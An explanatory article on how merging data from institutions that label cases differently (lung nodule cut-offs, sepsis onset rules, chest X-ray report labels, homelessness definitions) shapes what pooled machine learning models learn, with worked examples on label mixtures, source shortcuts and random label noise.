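# How merging inconsistently labeled institutional data distorts what trained models learn

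## What does it mean to merge data that institutions label differently?

Developers of machine learning models often have too few examples from any one hospital, agency or company, so they gather records from several and train a single model on all of them, which is called pooling. Each institution, site or study that contributes records is a source. Most of the records carry labels, such as "cancer" or "no cancer", and the model learns to predict the label from the rest of the record. Two sources may use the same label for different things, in which case the model learns from labels assigned under two different rules.

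Hospitals can label the same lung cancer screening scan differently. Suppose a smoker's first screening scan shows a solid, uncalcified nodule 5 mm across. Radiologists at a hospital that follows the criteria of the US National Lung Screening Trial (NLST) would label the scan positive, because those criteria count any noncalcified nodule with a longest diameter of at least 4 mm as positive (Cho, Kim and colleagues, *Incidence Lung Cancer after a Negative CT Screening*, 2020). Radiologists at a hospital that uses a newer scheme, Lung-RADS, would label it negative, because a solid nodule under 6 mm at a first scan belongs to category 2, which is a negative screen (American College of Radiology, *Lung RADS 2022*, 2022).

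Neither hospital has made a mistake. Lung-RADS uses the higher cut-off because it considerably lowers the rate of false alarms in the NLST population, according to *Performance of Lung-RADS in different target populations*. Other programs use different cut-offs. The Chinese program in *The impact of low‐dose CT on smoking behavior* counts solid nodules from 5 mm, and *Initial low-dose computed tomography screening results and summary of participant characteristics* applied both a 4 mm and a 5 mm criterion because it found no standard one. Each of these is a labeling convention, meaning a written or habitual rule that a source uses to label cases.

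### How conventions differ

The two hospitals differ in both their cut-off and what they measure. The NLST criteria use the longest diameter, while Lung-RADS uses the average of the long and short axes. A 7 by 4 mm nodule therefore measures 7 mm at one hospital and 5.5 mm at the other, so they would disagree about it even if both adopted a 6 mm cut-off. Cut-offs can also differ on graded scales. *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning* (Ianatchkova, 2026), a Delft thesis, works with hip X-rays graded on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale of osteoarthritis severity, where a yes/no label can start at grade 1 or grade 2. Such differences are comparatively mild, because both sources may still put patients in the same order of severity.

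Categories that share a name can also cover different things. The US federal departments for housing (HUD), education and health each define homelessness differently, and the data behind their definitions overlap without being the same, according to *Data Collection About People Experiencing Homelessness* (2022), a report from the federal council on homelessness (USICH). The Education Department includes children whose families share housing with others, but HUD does not, as the education news site K-12 Dive has reported. Schools identified 1.1 million homeless students in the 2020–21 school year, and Blad (2023) wrote in Education Week that most of them slept on couches or stayed in motels, which puts them outside HUD's tally. Changing a threshold would not reconcile the two counts, because HUD's tally excludes shared housing as a category.

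Institutions can look for the same thing but record it in different levels of detail. A hospital that uses Lung-RADS stores one of seven categories, from 0 (incomplete) to 4X, while another may store only "positive" or "negative". Collapsing the finer labels into the coarser ones works only if their boundaries line up. But Lung-RADS category 2 includes solid nodules on both sides of the NLST's 4 mm threshold, so nobody can recover the trial's label from the category alone.

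For events, the label includes a time. Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, has no visible starting moment, so researchers reconstruct one from the patient's record. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* puts onset at the first suspicion of infection, meaning the antibiotic order or the culture, whichever came first, provided that an organ dysfunction score reached 2 within a set window around that time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* puts onset at the point when a culture order, an antibiotic order and a rise of 2 or more in such a score are all in place. If a patient gets antibiotics and a blood culture at 8 in the morning and the score rises at 8 in the evening, the two onset times are twelve hours apart, and the vital signs recorded in between are labeled septic in one dataset and not yet septic in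 the other. Both papers cite the same consensus definition, Sepsis-3. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* compares three interpretations of onset within that definition.

Labels also depend on who, or what, assigns them. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) collected 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. A program labeled the training set by searching radiologists' written reports for set phrases, while three radiologists labeled the validation set by looking at the images. A training label of "pneumonia" therefore means that the report mentioned pneumonia in a certain way. Irvin and colleagues kept the label even though they noted that pneumonia is a clinical diagnosis, which an X-ray alone cannot settle.

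A single dataset can contain two labeling conventions. In *MIMIC-CXR-JPG* (Johnson, Lungren and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 377,110 chest X-ray images, one labeling program assigns "No Finding" when a report contains none of the listed findings and none of a fixed set of other phrases. The radiologist who annotated the test reports used that label only when the report's summary mentioned no abnormality. Companies that label data for perception systems, the software that interprets camera and sensor input, often lack a written standard. Practitioners quoted in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) described a field without common benchmarks, and the documented problems include ambiguous instructions and requirements that are lost between client and annotators. Some conventions are habits. *Deep EM with Hierarchical Latent Label Modelling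 for Multi-Site Prostate Lesion Segmentation* (2026) traces differences in how sites outline prostate lesions partly to how local experts train their colleagues.

In the labels that Johnson and colleagues published, 1 means that the report described the finding as present, 0 that the report ruled it out, −1 that the report was unclear, and an empty cell that the report did not mention it. At another source, an empty cell might mean "no". That reading would often be right, since radiologists tend to leave normal findings unstated, as *CLEAR* (2025) points out. But two radiologists who re-read CheXpert images for *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) saw findings, including enlarged hearts, that the original reports never mentioned. A developer who fills every blank with 0 therefore records every unmentioned finding as ruled out, a convention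 that no radiologist applied.

### Stacking and joining

Merging can mean two different operations. Stacking puts cases from several sources under one set of columns, which makes the table longer. It is increasingly common in biomedical research, where, according to *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (2026), researchers pool studies to get larger and more diverse samples than any one study provides. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) prepared seven chest X-ray datasets for stacking. They read the description of every label and arrived at 18 common labels. This matched the labels' names and descriptions, but not necessarily the labeling conventions. Cohen and colleagues suggest names like "NIH Pneumonia", after the US National Institutes of Health dataset, to show where a label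 came from.

Stacking makes disagreement hard to see because each patient normally appears under only one source and is labeled under one convention. Two women can each have a 5 mm nodule, one labeled positive by the first hospital and the other labeled negative by the second, without any row contradicting another. If someone then drops the source column, nothing in the data explicitly shows that the hospitals used different rules.

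Joining links different sources' records about the same person, which adds columns to the table. Often one source supplies the inputs and another the labels, as when a hospital's scans are joined to diagnoses from a cancer registry. Joining requires record linkage, which means deciding which records in different files belong to the same person. If a city joins its school records to its shelter records, a child who sleeps at a cousin's is homeless in the school's column and has no entry in the shelter's, but at least both columns are in the same row.

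The blank is now harder to interpret, though. The child may never have used a shelter, or the linkage may have missed a shelter record filed under a misspelled name. This error is called a missed match, while a false match attaches another child's record. A gap in a joined table may therefore reflect a difference in definitions or an error in linkage, and we can't tell which from the table alone. Differing definitions also affect the agencies themselves. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded in 2010 that differing definitions of homelessness would impede federal collaboration for as long as they lasted.

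### True state, label and input

Describing exactly how two sources differ requires three quantities. The true state, T, is the actual condition of the person or thing, such as a nodule of a certain width or a family on a sofa. The assigned label, L, is what the source recorded about it. The input, X, is what the model receives, such as a scan, a text or a row of measurements. Ianatchkova's thesis builds on this distinction. Below, P(L | T) means the probability of a label given a true state.

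*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes five ways medical image data can differ between settings, and three of them matter most for labels.

Annotation shift occurs when sources label the same underlying state differently. Ianatchkova defines it as a difference between sources in P(L | T), the probability of label L given underlying state T. The 5 mm nodule is an example.

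Prevalence shift is a difference between datasets in P(T), or how common the condition is. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 27 of 103 cases from Emory University were malignant, compared with 447 of 449 in another collection.

Acquisition shift occurs when the same state T appears differently in the recorded input X, so P(X | T) differs. The published version of *Causality matters in medical imaging* gives the example of a model trained on scans from a high-resolution research MRI machine and then used on scans from the weaker machines in ordinary clinics.

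(The other two are population shift, where the people differ, for instance in age, and manifestation shift, where the same disease takes a different form in the body.)

Castro and colleagues defined annotation shift as a change in P(L | X), the probability of a label given an image, so that the same image would tend to get different labels in different datasets. They tied it to labels that people derive from the image. To identify such labels, they asked whether digitally editing the image before it was labeled could have changed the label. Editing could change a hand-drawn tumor outline but not a biopsy result. A model trained on hand-drawn outlines learns to copy the annotators rather than find the true anatomy. Labels from radiology reports are harder to classify because the radiologist may have known the patient's blood test results as well as seen the image.

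The attraction of P(L | X) is that X and L are both in the data, whereas T usually isn't. Its weakness is that it mixes all three shifts together. If the labeler's decision depends only on the true state, then

P(L | X) = Σ P(L | T) × P(T | X), summed over the possible true states,

and by Bayes' rule P(T | X) is proportional to P(X | T) × P(T). The labeling convention, the appearance of the disease and its prevalence are all in there, and a change in any one of them can change the result.

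Suppose two hospitals both label scans using a biopsy that is never wrong, so their labeling conventions are identical. A faint shadow appears on 60% of scans of patients with cancer and 20% of scans of patients without it. At the first hospital, where 10% of patients have cancer, 6 in every 100 patients have both cancer and the shadow, and 18 have the shadow alone, so 25% of the shadows are labeled "cancer". At the second, where half the patients have cancer, those figures are 30 and 10, so the share is 75%. The shares differ only because cancer is more common at the second hospital, but an analyst comparing labels on similar-looking scans might conclude that it was much readier to call a shadow cancer. A difference in scanners can also change the share. If an older machine at the first hospital produced the shadow on 40% of scans of patients without cancer, the share there would drop from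 25% to about 14%, again with no change in how anyone labels.

A change in the images can change how people label them. Ianatchkova describes a radiologist who seems to change grading policy when given images from an unfamiliar scanner, though only the look of the disease has changed. *Deep EM with Hierarchical Latent Label Modelling for Multi-Site Prostate Lesion Segmentation* lists differences in imaging protocol among the causes of inconsistent lesion outlines, since they affect where a border seems to lie.

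A change in P(L | X) is therefore evidence of annotation shift only under further assumptions. Ianatchkova's main assumption is that the same true state produces comparable inputs at both sources. The biopsy example suggests that this is not enough, because the mix of patients must also be similar, or the images clear enough that prevalence hardly matters. Equal proportions of positive labels don't rule out annotation shift either, since a stricter convention at a hospital with sicker patients can produce the same percentage. Annotation shift could be checked directly by establishing T through biopsies, long-term follow-up or a panel of experts. Where none of these is available, Ianatchkova proposes indirect tests, which can make annotation shift more or less plausible but cannot prove it.

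For some labels, it is doubtful that T exists. A nodule has a width whoever measures it, but whether a sentence expresses fear may depend on the instructions annotators received. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026), a comparison of emotion labels across text datasets, describes a growing tendency to treat annotation design as part of the task. On that view, annotators who received different instructions for two datasets answered different questions, and neither set of labels is wrong.

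Researchers mostly measure these effects with two scores, AUROC and F1, which both treat the assigned label as correct. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's positive calls that are correct) and recall (the share of positive cases it finds), and a perfect score is 1. F1 depends on prevalence (the share of cases that are positive), as *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns. A model that finds 90% of positive cases and wrongly flags 10% of negative ones has an F1 of 0.90 where half the cases are positive and about 0.64 where a tenth are. Its AUROC would be the same in both places if the positive cases looked the same in each, and the negative cases did too.

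## How much do institutions' labels differ?

Two sets of labels can disagree because the institutions follow different rules, because people apply the same rule differently, or because labeling software misreads what people wrote. Many published disagreement rates combine these causes, so they are hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers held constant.

### Sepsis: several rules, one set of patients

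Sepsis allows an unusually clean comparison of labeling conventions because a computer can apply several written definitions to the same records without anyone judging individual cases. *Comparison of Sepsis Definitions as Automated Criteria* (2021) did this for 286,759 stays by adult nonsurgical patients at one hospital in St. Louis. It used four established sets of criteria: the consensus definitions Sepsis-1 and Sepsis-3, the Adult Sepsis Event of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and a quality measure from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS). It also counted the stays with a billing code for sepsis.

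| Rule | Stays labeled septic | Of these, stays with a sepsis billing code | Of these, deaths in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-1 | 11.3% | 37.4% | 13.6% |
| Sepsis-3 | 7.5% | 40.1% | 18.8% |
| Billing code alone | 7.2% | – | 20.4% |
| CMS measure | 4.8% | 48.5% | 22.5% |
| CDC Adult Sepsis Event | 4.4% | 54.5% | 24.1% |

The broadest rule labels more than twice as many stays septic as the narrowest. The two modern definitions also often select different stays, so a developer cannot treat the narrower one as a stricter threshold applied to the same group. Sepsis-3 selected 21,550 stays and the CDC rule 12,494, but only 7,763 met both. The other 4,731 stays that met the CDC rule did not meet Sepsis-3, and 30% of the stays that met either definition met both.

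Hospitals that use the same coding system can differ even more. US hospitals bill with a common set of diagnosis codes, but they vary in how readily doctors write "sepsis" in the chart and coders enter it on the claim. In *Variation in identifying sepsis and organ dysfunction*, Rhee, Jentzsch and colleagues (2019) compared claims from 193 US hospitals with clinical criteria applied to the same 4.3 million adult encounters. The criteria required a blood culture, antibiotics and signs of organ failure, such as mechanical ventilation. At the median hospital, 30% of the patients who met the criteria had sepsis on their claim. After a statistical adjustment for chance variation, the share ranged from 5% at the lowest hospital to 54% at the highest. If those two hospitals each treated 1,000 patients who met the criteria, they would contribute about 50 and 540 positive labels, respectively, to a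 pooled dataset.

When pooling data, the spread between hospitals matters more than the average. Claims captured liver injury badly everywhere, with a median of 36% and a range of only 29% to 44%. They captured acute kidney injury much better on average, at 66%, but ranged from 26% to 84%. A developer who looked only at the averages would prefer the kidney label, although hospitals apply it less evenly.

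Rhee and colleagues treat the clinical criteria as the standard, which is reasonable but imperfect because the criteria depend on a doctor having ordered a culture and antibiotics. A hospital that is slow to suspect infection will therefore appear to have less sepsis.

### Readers who follow the same instructions

People disagree even when they look at the same images for the same findings. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) reports how five radiologists independently read the 500 chest X-rays in CheXpert's test set. All five saw atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, on 32 images, and all five ruled it out on 200. They disagreed on the other 268. This disagreement is between individual readers, so even two hospitals with identical written rules would label many such images differently.

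Annotators may also agree less on one site's data than on another's. *An open natural language processing (NLP) framework for EHR-based clinical research* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2023) used 369 clinical notes about COVID-19 patients from the Mayo Clinic and the universities of Kentucky and Minnesota. A nurse with long annotation experience and a graduate student without clinical credentials marked 20 signs and symptoms in the notes. Their agreement, measured by F1, was 0.686 on the Mayo notes, 0.521 on Minnesota's and 0.373 on Kentucky's.

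The same two people labeled the notes from all three hospitals, so those figures measure how consistent these annotators were on unfamiliar notes, not how the hospitals' conventions differ. The annotators had trained only on Mayo notes, the outside notes took four months to collect, and Kentucky supplied only 20 of them. Agreement held up for some symptoms, such as sore throat, where it stayed between 0.69 and 0.80 at all three sites. For shortness of breath, it fell from 0.70 at Mayo to 0.30 at Minnesota and 0.24 at Kentucky. Having one central team label everything removes differences between local conventions, but the labels can still be more reliable for one source than for another.

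Researchers often try to resolve inconsistent labels through expert consensus. Bertram, Veta and colleagues (2020), in *Are pathologist-defined labels reproducible?*, tested this approach on TUPAC16, a public set of breast tumor images with labels for mitotic figures. These are dividing cells that pathologists count to judge how aggressive a tumor is. For the original labels, two pathologists screened the images independently and a panel of two more settled the disputes. Bertram and colleagues relabeled the same images by a different procedure. One pathologist screened them twice, a second classified every marked cell without seeing the first one's answers, software searched for cells they had missed, and the two pathologists then settled their disagreements together.

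Together, the two teams identified 2,312 mitotic figures in the training images and agreed on 1,239 of them, or 53.6%. Before any discussion, the two pathologists on the new team had agreed on 61.7% of the cells that either of them called mitotic. The two teams' consensus labels therefore matched slightly less often than the two pathologists' individual labels, though the second pathologist had the easier job of judging cells that a colleague had already found. Much of the difficulty seems to be finding the cells, since the new set contains 760 mitotic figures that the original set does not mark at all.

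Because the images were identical, Bertram and colleagues could also measure how the labels alone affect a model. The same type of network reached an F1 of 0.549 when trained and tested on the original labels, and 0.735 when trained and tested on the new ones. When it was trained on one team's labels and tested on the other's, it scored about 0.56, whichever team's labels were used for training.

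### Chest X-rays: rules, readers and software together

The NIH chest X-rays got their labels from a program that searched radiologists' reports. Google and the organizers of a pneumonia detection contest on the data science site Kaggle later had people label some of the same images by eye, with Google covering four findings. Cohen and colleagues matched the images and compared the labels using F1, which measures agreement on positive cases. Agreement with the NIH labels was generally poor, and the F1 for pneumonia was 10%.

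The F1 of 10% is low partly because the two sides were not labeling the same thing. The Kaggle radiologists marked "lung opacity", meaning any abnormally dense area in the lung, and Cohen and colleagues entered that label under both "lung opacity" and "pneumonia", though pneumonia is only one of several causes of an opacity. Suppose the NIH program labels 5 images in 100 as pneumonia, and the Kaggle radiologists mark an opacity on 30, including all 5. If we treat the NIH labels as correct, the Kaggle labels have perfect recall but a precision of only one in six, so the F1 is 29% even though nobody has made an error. The F1 doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from this difference in category. When both relabeling groups looked for opacity, their F1 was 73%, which is a fairer measure of how two groups of human readers differ on these images. Even within the Google group, the three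 readers were not unanimous on opacity for 10% of images.

Cohen and colleagues thought that software was not the main cause. They cited the two programs that labeled the MIMIC-CXR reports, which gave opposite labels for a finding in at most 0.6% of cases, the rate for fractures. But few patients have fractures, so two programs can agree on almost every report and still disagree about many of the fractures. In the part of MIMIC-CXR that Cohen and colleagues used, one program found 972 fractures and the other 696. Two programs can also agree because they make the same mistake.

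A more recent audit attributes more of the problem to software. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) asked two radiologists to review 120 images from each of two datasets, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, with 20 images for each of six labels. The radiologists agreed with 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels and with 49% and 50% of the CheXpert labels. For pneumonia, agreement ranged from 15% to 45%. The audit did not include NIH images, so it does not retest the 10% figure, but its results point in the same direction for datasets that developers commonly pool with NIH's.

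Rafferty and Rajan then checked the written reports. Of the 70 CheXpert images on which at least one radiologist rejected the label, the report was consistent with the radiologist's reading in 64. In one of their examples, the report contained nothing to suggest pneumonia but the image was still labeled "pneumonia", which is a software error rather than a difference of convention. Other disagreements have other causes. The two radiologists differed from each other on about a fifth of the images. In MIMIC-CXR, agreement was lowest, at 15% and 30%, for "lung cancer", but Rafferty and Rajan had renamed this label from the datasets' "lung lesion". A lesion need not be cancer, so the renaming may have produced some of the disagreement. The sample is also small.

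Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) did the most to separate these causes in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*. The same two radiologists labeled 650 examinations from Cambridge University Hospitals by hand, once from the image alone and once from the report alone, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements about the images. Of the 794 findings labeled positive from the images, 59% were labeled negative from the reports. Of the 618 labeled positive from the reports, 40% were labeled negative from the images.

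To find out how much of this came from inconsistent reading, Fytas and colleagues used kappa, a measure that corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two labelers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The researchers weighted kappa so that a disagreement between "positive" and "negative" counted more than one between "positive" and "uncertain". When the two radiologists labeled reports, kappa was between 0.80 and 0.94 for the four findings common enough to analyze. When they labeled images, it was as low as 0.15, for atelectasis.

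Consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, shows the difference most clearly. The radiologists agreed almost perfectly about which reports described it (0.94), so careless reading of the reports can't explain why the report labels and image labels barely agreed (about 0.22). The radiologist who settled the disputes cited clinical history, which the writer of a report has and someone looking only at the image lacks. Pooling report labels from one hospital with image labels from another therefore mixes two labeling conventions, even if the same radiologists could have produced both.

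Labeling conventions can also differ in which part of a radiology report annotators read. Fytas and colleagues had annotators label the "findings" section and the summarizing "impression" separately for 735 MIMIC-CXR images. The average kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.31, even though the same doctor had written both sections of each report.

### Beyond scans and hospital records

Research clinics can differ just as much when they diagnose behavior. *A multisite study of the clinical diagnosis of different autism spectrum disorders* (Lord, Petkova and colleagues, 2012) covered 2,102 people aged 4 to 18 at 12 university-based sites. Clinicians at every site used the same standardized tests, and the distribution of scores was similar across sites, but the distribution of diagnoses was not. According to *Diagnoses of Autism Spectrum Disorders Vary Widely Across Clinics* (2011), an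 announcement from the lead author's hospital, NewYork-Presbyterian, one site diagnosed every participant with autistic disorder, while others gave that diagnosis to fewer than half, and the share with Asperger syndrome ranged from zero to nearly 21%.

Lord and colleagues fitted classification trees, which predict a diagnosis through a series of cut-offs, to learn how each site made its diagnoses. Verbal IQ weighed heavily at most sites, but the cut-offs differed strikingly. The clinicians had trained together on the tests but not on how to turn the results into a diagnosis, so the differences reflect each site's habitual conventions. Lord suggested that local incentives might matter, since some regions reserve services for children diagnosed with autistic disorder, while in others that diagnosis limits a child's choice of school.

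Abusive language datasets contain different texts, so the evidence that their labels differ comes mostly from their definitions. *Define Your Terms* (2024) lists the definitions used by several of these datasets. One definition excludes blasphemy and the denial of historical events from hate speech, while another includes posts that glorify hateful organizations. A post that praises a violent racist group without insulting anyone is hate speech under the second definition, but might not be under one that requires an expression of hatred or an insult. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review, treats offensive language as broader than abusive language, which implies intent, and hate speech as a subset of both.

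The size of the positive class can vary several times over depending on which labels a developer counts as positive. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) uses a collection of tweets with 27,150 labeled abusive, 4,965 hateful and 53,851 normal. Hateful tweets alone make up about 6% of these, and hateful and abusive tweets together make up 37%. The paper also uses Wikipedia comments labeled "toxic", meaning likely to drive someone out of a conversation, and treats abusive, hateful, sexist and racist tweets as their counterpart.

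Definitions of recidivism, the outcome that many criminal justice risk scores are meant to predict, also vary. A US jurisdiction may count a new arrest, a new conviction or any return to prison, and may follow people for one year or several. Someone who goes back to prison after 18 months for missing parole appointments is a recidivist under a three-year "return to prison" rule, but not under a "new conviction" rule or any one-year rule.

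Software defect datasets can give identical code different labels. They label each module of a program "defective" or "clean" in each release, usually by tracing later bug fixes back to the releases they affect. In *An extensive empirical study of inconsistent labels in multi-version-project defect data sets*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2021) searched five such datasets for modules whose label had changed between releases but whose code had not. More than 90% of the releases contained some. Different labeling rules also produce different labels. In one worked example, counting fixes made within six months of a release marks modules A and B as defective, counting fixes up to the next release marks A, B and C, and relying on the versions named in bug reports marks A and C.

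Unchanged code can correctly receive two different labels. Liu, Guo and colleagues note that some bugs come from outside the code, as when a library upgrade breaks a module that nobody has touched. The module can then be clean in one release and defective in the next, because its true state depends on something that the input does not include.

### Differences in patients and equipment

None of these studies directly measured how differently two hospitals would label the same patients in their ordinary work, which is what a developer pooling their data would most like to know. The TUPAC16 and X-ray relabelings used the same images, but research teams labeled them outside normal hospital routine. Rhee and colleagues compared real hospitals, but on different patients.

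Some of the spread in billing codes could therefore come from differences between patients. In the St. Louis figures, the groups with higher death rates were also more likely to have a sepsis code, which suggests that staff record sepsis more reliably in sicker patients. If so, a hospital with many severe cases would have a higher capture rate than one with mild cases, even if both had the same recording habits. Lord and colleagues come closest to excluding this explanation because they measured participants with the same tests and found little difference between sites. Even so, Lord noted that clinicians may vary in how they take irritability and hyperactivity into account.

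Image resolution causes a similar difficulty. Rafferty and Rajan point out that most public X-ray datasets have far lower resolution than the originals. When their two radiologists disagreed, usually one accepted the label and the other saw nothing wrong or could not make out the abnormality. Someone relabeling a public image may disagree with the original report partly because the first radiologist had a higher-resolution image, and the size of that effect could differ between sources.

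Kappa, like F1, also depends on how common the condition is. Suppose two readers each catch 90% of true cases, wrongly flag 10% of patients without the condition, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 82% of patients whatever the prevalence. Their kappa will be 0.64 if half the patients have the condition, but only 0.25 if 5% do, because they would then agree on "negative" much more often by chance.

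## What does a model learn when the same case is labeled differently at different sites?

A model trained on pooled data learns a weighted average of its sources' labeling conventions. For any input, the weight on a source is the chance that a case with that input came from there:

P(L | X) = Σ P(s | X) × P_s(L | X), summed over the sources s.

Here P_s(L | X) is the chance that source s would give the label L to a case with input X. For example, suppose the pooled data contain 100 nearly identical scans, 70 from a hospital that labels all such scans positive and 30 from a hospital that labels none of them positive. Then 70 of the 100 scans are labeled positive.

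The model's output moves toward that average because of how developers train it. The usual training penalty for a yes/no label is the log loss. If a share p of the cases with some input are positive and the model outputs the probability q for them, the average penalty is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = p. The best possible output for the 100 scans is therefore 0.7. Real networks only approximate this, since they have limited data and use the same weights for every input.

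If the model must output a label instead of a probability, the best choice is the most common label among cases with that input. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) states more formally that the best classifier that ignores the source is the best classifier for the "average" domain, meaning the distribution of cases when their sources aren't recorded.

Some researchers have built such averages on purpose. When a new case's origin is unknown, the classifier in *Domain Adaptation for Statistical Classifiers* (2011) weights a specialized model and a general model by the probability that the case belongs to each. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018) shows that a weighted combination of source-specific predictors is the right solution when future cases come from an unknown mixture of the sources. But doctors at one hospital usually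 want that hospital's answer or the medically correct one, and the average may not match either.

By Bayes' rule, P(s | X), the probability that input X came from source s, is proportional to the source's share of the pool times how common the input is at that source. If inputs have the same distribution at every source, P(s | X) equals each source's share of the pool, and the model averages the labeling conventions in those proportions. If the input identifies its source, for example through a mark that only one hospital's scanners leave, P(s | X) is 1 for that source and 0 for the others, and the model reproduces that source's convention.

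### Two hospitals with different cut-offs

Suppose a disease has a severity between 0 and 1, all severities are equally common at two hospitals, and the model receives only the exact severity. Hospital A labels a case positive when its severity is above 0.4, and hospital B does so above 0.6. Hospital A supplies 70% of the pooled cases.

| Severity | Share of cases | A's label | B's label | Best output |
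|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 40% | negative | negative | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20% | positive | negative | 0.7 |
| Above 0.6 | 40% | positive | positive | 1 |

With the usual threshold of 0.5, the model flags every case above 0.4, which is A's rule. B labels 40% of its patients positive, but the model flags 60%, because it also flags the 20% between the two cut-offs. A third of its positive calls at B are therefore wrong by B's standard. Pooled accuracy is still 94%, because only 30% of the cases came from B and the model is wrong on 20% of those.

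If B supplies 70% of the cases instead, the output between the cut-offs is 0.3 and the model follows B's rule, even though the patients and doctors at each hospital are the same. It now contradicts A's label on 20% of A's cases, and the pooled accuracy is again 94%. When the hospitals contribute about equally, a few extra records from either one can change which rule the model follows.

The threshold also affects which hospital's rule the model follows. With 70% of the cases from A, raising the threshold to 0.8 would make the model follow B's rule, with a pooled accuracy of 86%. A developer who picks the threshold with the best pooled accuracy will therefore end up with the larger hospital's convention, probably without knowing there was a choice.

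Each hospital's weight depends on how many of the borderline cases it sends, so the model can follow the smaller hospital's rule. Suppose that 60% of B's patients, rather than 20%, fall between the cut-offs. Of every 100 pooled cases, 14 are then borderline cases from A and 18 are from B. The model's output for these cases is 14/32, or 0.44, so it follows B's rule even though A supplied 70% of the records.

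When more than two sources differ only in their cut-offs, the model's output at any severity is the combined share of the sources whose cut-offs are below that severity. For example, three hospitals might supply 40%, 35% and 25% of the cases and use cut-offs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The output is 0.4 just above the first cut-off and 0.75 just above the second, so applying a decision threshold of 0.5 to the output reproduces the second hospital's cut-off, even though that hospital is neither the largest nor the strictest.

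When sites base their labels on different kinds of evidence, the average can be a rule that no site uses. For example, one clinic might label pneumonia whenever the patient has a fever, a second whenever there is a cough, and a third whenever the X-ray shows an opacity. If the clinics are the same size, a patient with a fever, a cough and a clear X-ray is positive at two of the three, so the model outputs 0.67. The model therefore flags patients who have at least two of the three signs.

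Inputs in real datasets usually contain partial clues to their source. If a small mark appeared on 90% of A's images and 10% of B's in the first version of the two-hospital example, the best output between the cut-offs would be 0.95 for an image with the mark and 0.21 for one without it. Two patients with identical disease would then get opposite answers if only one of their images had the mark. Yet using the mark would raise pooled accuracy from 94% to 98%, so ordinary training would favor a model that uses it. This is a source shortcut, in which a model uses signs of where a case came from to predict its label. Researchers have found such shortcuts in models trained on hospital images.

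### What the 0.7 means

In the example, the output of 0.7 is A's share of the records. People normally read such an output as doubt about the patient, as if 7 in 10 patients like this one had the condition. But the model already has the exact severity, which A would certainly label positive and B would certainly label negative. Another blood test or a sharper scan would not change the output, but adding records from B to the training data would lower it.

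This is a problem for anyone who uses the output to decide which cases need a second look, because an output of 0.7 could also come from a pool with a single labeling convention where the evidence for these patients is mixed. In that situation, a further test might settle the matter.

Zepf, Petersen and colleagues (2023), in *That Label's Got Style*, studied networks that produce a range of plausible outlines for an object in an image. The range should reflect how much experts disagree. The researchers used skin lesion images whose outlines came in three styles: tight ones from a semi-automatic tool, smoother ones from an automatic tool, and loose polygons that specialists drew by hand. One network learned from all three styles without any record of which was which. Its outlines enclosed on average 6,019 more pixels than the tight ones, on images of 65,536 pixels. When the researchers gave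 a network the style as an extra input and requested the tight style, its outlines enclosed on average only 311 more pixels.

Individual results vary very widely around these averages. A network trained only on tight outlines also overshot, by 4,879 pixels, perhaps because it had just 62 training examples. On a second dataset, microscope images of cells, the excess was 370 pixels without the style input and 43 with it. A network trained only on tight outlines overshot by 584 pixels on that dataset, even though it had 1,170 examples, so mixing styles can't be the whole explanation for the oversized outlines. Still, much of the apparent uncertainty about an object's border disappeared once the network had the style.

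A related problem arises when some sources outline a structure and others leave it out. According to *Mask-HybridGNet* (2026), networks that classify an image pixel by pixel then learn unpredictable patterns about when to outline the structure. One possible reason follows from the mixture formula. If about half of the training images have the outline, the network's outputs are close to the threshold, and small differences between images can determine whether it outlines the structure.

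### Random errors and differences of convention

It is tempting to treat such disagreements as noise, which a large dataset will average out. This is correct for one kind of error. Suppose that every label in a dataset has the same chance η of being flipped, whatever the case. A model can disagree with a recorded label in two ways: it is wrong and the label is intact, or it is right and the label has flipped. Adding the two gives

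error on the noisy labels = η + (1 − 2η) × true error.

When fewer than half of the labels are flipped at random, a model with a lower true error also has a lower error on the noisy labels. For example, if 30% of labels are flipped, a perfect model has an error of 30% on the noisy labels, and a model with a true error of 20% has an error of 38%. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) reviews this result, which goes back to Angluin and Laird (1988).

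Models need more training examples when labels contain random errors. Diochnos proves a bound in which the number of examples that guarantees a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the error rate. At an error rate of 30%, the bound is about six times as large as it is for clean labels.

If hospital B's rule is taken as the truth, A's labels are wrong for the 20% of its cases that lie between the cut-offs, which makes 14% of all the labels in the pool wrong. These errors make up 70% of the labels between the cut-offs, so the model learns the opposite of B's rule there, even though the overall error rate is low. If the same number of errors were spread at random over all cases, the model would still learn B's rule, but the same bound would require about twice as much data.

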